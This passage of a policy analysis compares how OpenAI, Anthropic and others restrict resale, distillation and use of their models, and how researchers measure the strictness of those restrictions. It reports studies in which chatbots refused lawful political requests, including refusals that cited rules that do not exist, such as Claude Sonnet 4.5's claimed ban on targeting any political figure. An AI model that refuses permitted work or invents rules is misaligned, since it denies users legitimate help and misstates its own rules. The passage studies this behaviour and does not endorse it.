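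Miao's main example is b.ai, a reseller founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun. It has more than 2 million users and lets customers log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. OpenAI's conditions would be hard for b.ai to meet, because a service that does not know who its customers are can do little to investigate them or stop banned ones from returning. Miao expects b.ai to change its business substantially or stop offering GPT.

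Miao suggests that OpenAI prefers licensing resellers to banning them because they reach small customers that would be costly for it to serve, and can warn it about suspicious traffic. Approval may also favor large routers such as OpenRouter over small ones that can't afford compliance staff.

The commercial explanation fits the cheap resellers well, but they were probably already breaking OpenAI's rules by using pooled accounts, so OpenAI would not have needed a new approval requirement to ban them. The requirement makes more difference to honest intermediaries, which pay OpenAI the full price and now have to police their customers as well. The safety argument is stronger for them, because without coordination a person banned by OpenAI could sign up with a router and keep using OpenAI's models.

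### From "do not compete" to a clause on training material

AI developers' first restrictions on building rival models were short. By March 2023, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. Its November 2023 business terms kept the ban but made two exceptions. Customers could train models that sort or classify data, as long as they did not distribute them, and could fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. The ban was an ordinary commercial restriction, and OpenAI did not present it as a safety measure.

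Meta had a similar clause in its Llama 2 license but relaxed it in July 2024. From Llama 3.1 onward, developers could use the model's output to improve other models if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Meta gave its models away and wanted others to build on them, so it had less to lose than a company that charged by the token.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction with its November 2026 policy, which bans using its models to create or select training material for any model intended as a substitute for its own. The ban covers practice tasks, scoring guides and the simulated environments in which developers train agents. Customers may not do this work for others or have others do it for them. Research, benchmarking and ordinary product development remain allowed, and a customer's contract can permit more.

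OpenAI now justifies the restriction on safety grounds. A model trained on GPT's output can acquire GPT's abilities without its safeguards, and OpenAI argues that capable models should have safeguards proportionate to their risks before anyone deploys them.

The greater detail closes some loopholes. A data-labeling firm that used GPT to grade answers for a client can no longer defend itself by arguing that it only did the grading and did not develop a rival. But the policy also applies when someone later uses the results of an evaluation for training. If a university publishes GPT's answers to test questions and a competitor trains on them a year later, the competitor has clearly done what OpenAI wanted to prevent, but it is less clear whether the university has broken the rules. A cautious university might publish only the scores.

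Anthropic's usage policy has a much shorter rule that is broader in one respect. It forbids training any AI model on Claude's output without permission, even one that doesn't compete with Claude. For example, a bank might want to label old transactions with an AI model and train its own fraud detector on the labels. OpenAI's policy would allow this because a fraud detector is no substitute for ChatGPT, but Anthropic's would require the bank to get permission first.

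### Account bans and accusations against Chinese companies

Henderson and Lemley pointed out that courts may refuse to enforce bans on training competing models. Developers have mostly relied on closing accounts instead. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had detected several unauthorized distillation campaigns that year and was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The numbers rose sharply over the summer, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). OpenAI also shares information that helps other developers recognize the same groups.

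These figures count accounts, not people or companies. One campaign can use thousands of fake accounts, so a week with many bans might reflect a single customer. OpenAI also does not report how many of the bans were mistakes.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies described distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported.

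Distillation itself is common and not illegal, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice in talks with the United States that July. An unnamed US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one of several reasons. Their account seems more plausible, since these companies also employ skilled researchers and publish original methods, but outsiders can't measure how much any one model gained from training on another's output.

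### How much of this is about safety

The safety argument against distillation is stronger than it was in 2023. GPT-4 could write a persuasive email, but the models of 2026 can find serious flaws in software and help design proteins. If another company copies those abilities into an open-weight model with weak safeguards, nobody can withdraw it once it is released. The verification programs would then achieve much less, because an attacker rejected by Anthropic could download a model that does similar work.

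But OpenAI's clause on competing models does not closely match how dangerous a model is. A startup that trained a small translation model on GPT's output would break the rule if it sold the model as a substitute, although a translation model poses little danger. A rival that trained on GPT's output would also break it, even if its safeguards were stricter than OpenAI's. A specialized biology model could be far more dangerous, but the clause might not cover it if it did not compete with OpenAI's products, and OpenAI would have to rely on its other rules to stop it. A rule written purely for safety would depend on what the new model could do and how well its developer safeguarded it.

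OpenAI also introduced the ban years before it gave safety as a reason, which suggests it would have restricted rivals anyway. The safety explanation could still be sincere, because the risks have changed, and safety does explain why the company put so much more effort into enforcement in 2026.

The verification programs are easier to explain as safety measures. Mythos costs the same as Fable, so Anthropic earns no premium by making customers apply, and the requirement annoys some who are willing to pay. The ownership rule cost Anthropic revenue too, though the company said it hoped the rule would also hold back foreign competitors. The limits on subscriptions mostly protect revenue and computing capacity. OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries serves partly safety and partly commercial interests, and its effect will depend on whether the company rejects resellers for poor safeguards or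 for low prices.

### Resale bans at AI companies and broadband providers

Broadband companies had faced a similar problem with flat fees. In Wu's survey, resale bans were most common where customers shared capacity. Anthropic's limit on outside tools resembles those broadband contracts. Anthropic directs users of outside agents to a product that costs them more, as Comcast did with its VPN users.

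Capacity is a much weaker reason to restrict resale of the API. A router pays for each token its customers use, so OpenAI earns more as traffic grows and can buy more computers. The better precedent for the approval rule is the spam ban that internet carriers made smaller providers pass on to their own customers. OpenAI requires much the same of routers, but they must also get permission before they start.

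In 2002, US telephone companies still had a legal duty to share their lines with competing DSL companies. AI intermediaries have no similar protection, so OpenAI can refuse to serve a router without justifying the decision to a regulator.

The bans on distillation have no close equivalent in broadband contracts. A company that trains a good enough model on GPT's output may never need to buy from OpenAI again. A cable customer could not have built a new network by using the existing one heavily, and even a customer who resold a connection still depended on the cable company to carry the traffic.

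## Measuring how strict the policies are

Anthropic's policy is stricter than OpenAI's for a bank that wants to train a fraud detector on a model's output, but less strict for a campaign that wants to send mass emails. Researchers therefore need a common measure to compare whole policies, and the simplest is the number of things each policy prohibits.

### Counting prohibitions

Klyman's 2024 study is a useful baseline because Klyman used the same counting method for all 30 developers. Klyman read each policy line by line, listed every distinct use it prohibited, and checked all the policies again against the combined list. Different actions involving the same thing counted once, so generating spam and distributing it were both "spam". A policy got a 1 for a category if it used nearly identical wording and a 0 otherwise.

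The result was a grid of 30 developers and 127 categories. Anthropic had the most prohibitions, with 69. OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each, and Meta and Stability AI had 44 each. Small differences mean little because the labeling is nonexhaustive, according to the notes to Klyman's published data, which also list 128 categories rather than 127.

A policy that names more prohibited categories is not necessarily stricter. Only 21 of the 30 developers explicitly prohibited harm to children or child sexual abuse material, but the other nine covered it by banning illegal content in general. More than 40 of the 127 categories concern content that may be illegal anyway, so a developer could name all of them and prohibit almost nothing new.

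The grid also counts every ban equally. Llama 2's license prohibited uses related to operating "heavy machinery" that risked death or injury, without defining the term. Klyman says this could cover a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. A ban on plagiarism would count the same. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 prohibitions and other developers averaged 20, possibly because a long list has little downside for a developer that can't enforce it against individual users.

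Counts are also unreliable for tracking one company over time. Anthropic's September 2023 policy, probably the version Klyman counted, has 35 entries in its lists of prohibited uses. The June 2024 version has 68 and the November 2026 version has 88. By that measure the policy became much stricter, but over the same period Anthropic began to allow ordinary political campaigning.

### Testing what chatbots refuse

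Another approach is to ask chatbots for controversial but lawful text and record how often they refuse. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has done this several times. For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave six chatbots the same 28 prompts in January 2024. Some prompts asked for the arguments behind a view, such as that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments, and others asked for a Facebook post promoting the view. The chatbots refused 41% of the prompts on average.

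The size of this test is often confused. In FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, Mchangama later described it as 268 prompts, with refusals above 40% in 2024 and about 25% when the think tank repeated its tests in 2025. The 268 is probably a slip, because 28 prompts for each of six chatbots makes 168. The 41% figure comes from only 140 of those, because the think tank left out Cohere's chatbot, which often argued the opposite of what it was asked. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (2024) also gives 140.

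In a larger test between 26 August and 10 September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave 64 prompts to each of eight models. They also scored each company's written policies, mainly on how precisely the policies defined hate speech and disinformation and whether they justified the restrictions. A higher score means the policies protect free expression better.

| Developer | Prompts answered, January 2024 | Prompts answered, August–September 2025 | Policy score, 2025 (out of 16) |
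|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Not tested | 100% | 11 |
| Meta | Not tested | 95% | 3 |
| Mistral AI | Not tested | 95% | 4 |
| Google | 46% | 91% | 4 |
| OpenAI | 71% | 80% | 4 |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | 80% | 3 |
| Anthropic | 36% | 73% | 7 |
| Alibaba | Not tested | 53% | 2 |

The eight models refused about 17% of the prompts on average, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 41% refused in 2024, because the later test added permissive models such as Grok. Both tests included models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose average refusal rate fell from 49% to about 19%. Facebook posts made up a little under two thirds of the prompts in both tests, so a change in the mix of prompts does not explain the fall.

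The written policies did not reliably predict how the models behaved. Anthropic had the second-best policy score and the second-lowest share of prompts answered. Meta had one of the lowest policy scores, but its model answered nearly every prompt.

Anthropic's policy on political advocacy became stricter while Claude refused fewer requests for Facebook posts. In January 2024 the policy prohibited political advocacy only for businesses, but Claude refused all 18 requests. The June 2024 policy extended the ban to everyone and was still in force during the 2025 test, when Claude wrote 58% of the posts. Someone who read only the policies would have concluded that Anthropic had become stricter about such posts.

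Refusal tests have their own weaknesses. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues submitted each prompt once, in English, and did not follow up, although a model can answer the same question differently on another try. The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. In 2024, Inflection's chatbot Pi was asked why some people want to exclude transgender women from women's tournaments. It gave their reasons in 55 words and rebutted them in 92, and the researchers counted this as an answer. The Future of Free Speech's summary of the 2025 project uses the term "soft moderation" for a milder form of the same problem, in which a model redirects the request without refusing it.

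### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested a narrower kind of speech. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), it gave ten models from six companies seven kinds of request in March 2026. Two asked for criticism of a government or leader, in a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Others asked for opinions or for content about violence.

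The targets came from five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. An automated classifier sorted them into refusals and answers, and agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time on a test sample.

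The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia, so no Thai or Chinese law applied to the user. For both groups of countries, the models refused 41% of requests for opinions and more than 90% of requests for content about violence.

Refusal rates differed widely between models. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers and limericks. GPT-5.2 was cautious but even-handed, refusing 23% for permissive places and 24% for restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused none for permissive places and 30% for restrictive ones.

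Some refusals cited policies that do not seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it could not target any political figure "regardless of country", but it made one against Donald Trump all five times it was asked. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) opens with this contrast, but the contrast does not hold for every Claude model. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 47.5% of the flyers and limericks about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US, compared with 7.5% for Sonnet 4.5.

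By the time of the test, Anthropic's policy no longer prohibited honest political advocacy, so many of Opus 4.1's refusals had no basis in the written rules. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, a month before it relaxed the policy, and released Sonnet 4.5 two weeks after the change. This timing may explain some of the gap between the two models, because changing a policy doesn't retrain a model that has already been released. But the models also differ in size and design, so the timing could be a coincidence.

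The study shows how the models behave, but the Board could not tell whether the companies had chosen these restrictions or the models had picked them up from their training data. For example, a user in Australia who can't get a flyer about the Thai king does not know whether Google chose that restriction. The Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

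### Tracking edits between versions

Researchers can find out when rules changed by comparing successive versions of the documents. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, did this for privacy policies, which tell users what data a company collects about them. They excluded usage policies, so their findings do not show whether rules for users became stricter. Their method could work for usage policies too.

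They collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The earliest took effect in February 2021 and the latest in July 2025. A program then compared each version with the next as follows:

1. It split both versions into sentences and ignored any that were identical.
2. It paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one that was still available.
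3. If their similarity score was above 0.5, it labeled the pair a modification. Otherwise it labeled the old sentence a deletion.
4. It labeled any new sentences left over as additions.

Tao and colleagues identified 3,463 edits to companies' policies. Two of the researchers sorted the edits by topic and agreed on 92.8% of them before discussing the rest. The team also compared the dates of new versions with a timeline of events, and found that companies often revised their policies when launching products and responded more slowly to regulators.

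Applied to usage policies, the program would find changes that a company's announcement left out, such as Anthropic's more detailed weapons rule of 2025. But its similarity scores don't show whether a change makes a policy stricter or looser. Adding "not" to a sentence, for example, might reverse its meaning but barely change its score. Someone still has to read each edit to decide whether it permits more or less, which is harder than deciding its topic.

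### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The following table applies such a reading to Anthropic's policy. It marks each change as tighter, looser, or "clearer" if it only explains or names what the earlier text already covered. The middle column covers only the changes that Anthropic announced in 2025, including its separate regional rules, so a few smaller edits in the last column may date from the 2025 version.

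| Kind of rule | September 2023 to June 2024 | June 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tighter: no accounts for people in unsupported locations | Tighter: no companies majority-owned from unsupported regions | Clearer: policy names the regional rules |
| Purpose | Tighter on advocacy by individuals, looser on sports betting | Looser: honest campaigning allowed | Looser on voter targeting, tighter on machinery |
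| Content | Tighter: gore and false health information added | No announced change | Looser on depicting violence, tighter on cruelty toward models |
| Sharing | Tighter: automatic publishing becomes high-risk | No announced change | Looser on automatic publishing, tighter on networks of disguised sites |
| Resale and competition | Looser or clearer: training on output banned only if unauthorized | No announced change | Tighter: unauthorized resale banned |
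| Enforcement | Tighter: monitoring and termination added | No announced change | Tighter: suspicion of a violation is enough |

Several cells needed two verdicts, because one revision can loosen one rule and tighten another of the same kind. For example, the June 2024 policy prohibited content that would "promote, trivialize, or depict" graphic violence. The November 2026 policy replaces "depict" with "glorify", so a novelist can now use Claude to write a realistic battle scene, as long as the scene does not celebrate the killing. The same version also forbids sustained cruelty toward the model. Combining the two changes into a single content score would require someone to decide how much weight to give each.

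The choice of starting point also affects the result. Anthropic's 2026 policy lists a warning as a possible response to violations, as its 2023 policy did. The June 2024 policy did not, so a comparison that starts there makes the warning look like a new, milder penalty.

The competition rule is the hardest to code. In September 2023 Anthropic prohibited using prompts and results to train an AI model. In June 2024 it prohibited only their "unauthorized" use for this purpose. Careful coders could disagree about whether the change made the rule looser or clearer. They could mark it as looser because a bank that trained a fraud detector with Anthropic's permission would have broken the first text but not the second. They could mark it as clearer because Anthropic could always have given the bank permission by contract, and a bank without permission was no better off after the change.

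The first coder judges the rule's wording, and the second judges its effect. The second reading is a more convincing account of what customers could do, but the first is easier for other researchers to repeat because it requires no guesses about private contracts. The choice also affects the overall pattern. If the 2024 change counts as looser, Anthropic relaxed its competition rule and then tightened it in 2026, but if the change only made the rule clearer, the rule never loosened. Anyone who codes policies this way should choose one approach beforehand and report which changes would be coded differently under the other.

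### What companies disclose about enforcement

Even perfect coding of a policy's text does not show how often the company enforces it. Klyman reports that in 2024, 10 of 14 developers disclosed some general information about enforcement. Only eight said whether users could appeal, and only seven said whether they told users the reason for a penalty. Google disclosed that it had never taken any enforcement action under its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy.

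Google's answer means that the policy's list of prohibitions had little to do with whether anyone lost an account. The company punished nobody, but its model still restricted users. In January 2024 its chatbot refused more than half of the think tank's prompts.

Companies have since become somewhat more open with individual users. In 2025 Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that several companies explained refusals and let people appeal account suspensions. The companies told the public less, particularly about government requests to remove content or suspend accounts. OpenAI's weekly figures on distillation are unusually specific, but they cover only one rule and do not show how many violations OpenAI missed.

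The gap between written rules and enforcement limits every measure of strictness. Counting prohibitions gives a rule that a company enforces daily the same weight as one it no longer enforces, and comparing versions of a policy has the same problem. Refusal tests come closer to what users experience, but they record only the model's reply. If the model answers a request and the company suspends the account a week later, the test counts the request as allowed.

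Researchers also avoid testing some of the most important rules. The Future of Free Speech used only lawful prompts, and the Oversight Board did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. A researcher who asked for malware to see whether the company noticed could lose their account. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from their policies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to punish such work disproportionately.

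Klyman suggests collecting data from users, by surveying them or asking them to donate their chat logs. That would reveal penalties that companies do not report, but people who feel wrongly punished may be more likely to take part than people caught sending spam. AI companies could provide better evidence by publishing, for each rule, how many accounts they warned or suspended, how many users appealed and how many appeals succeeded. Social media companies already publish regular reports on how they enforce their rules.
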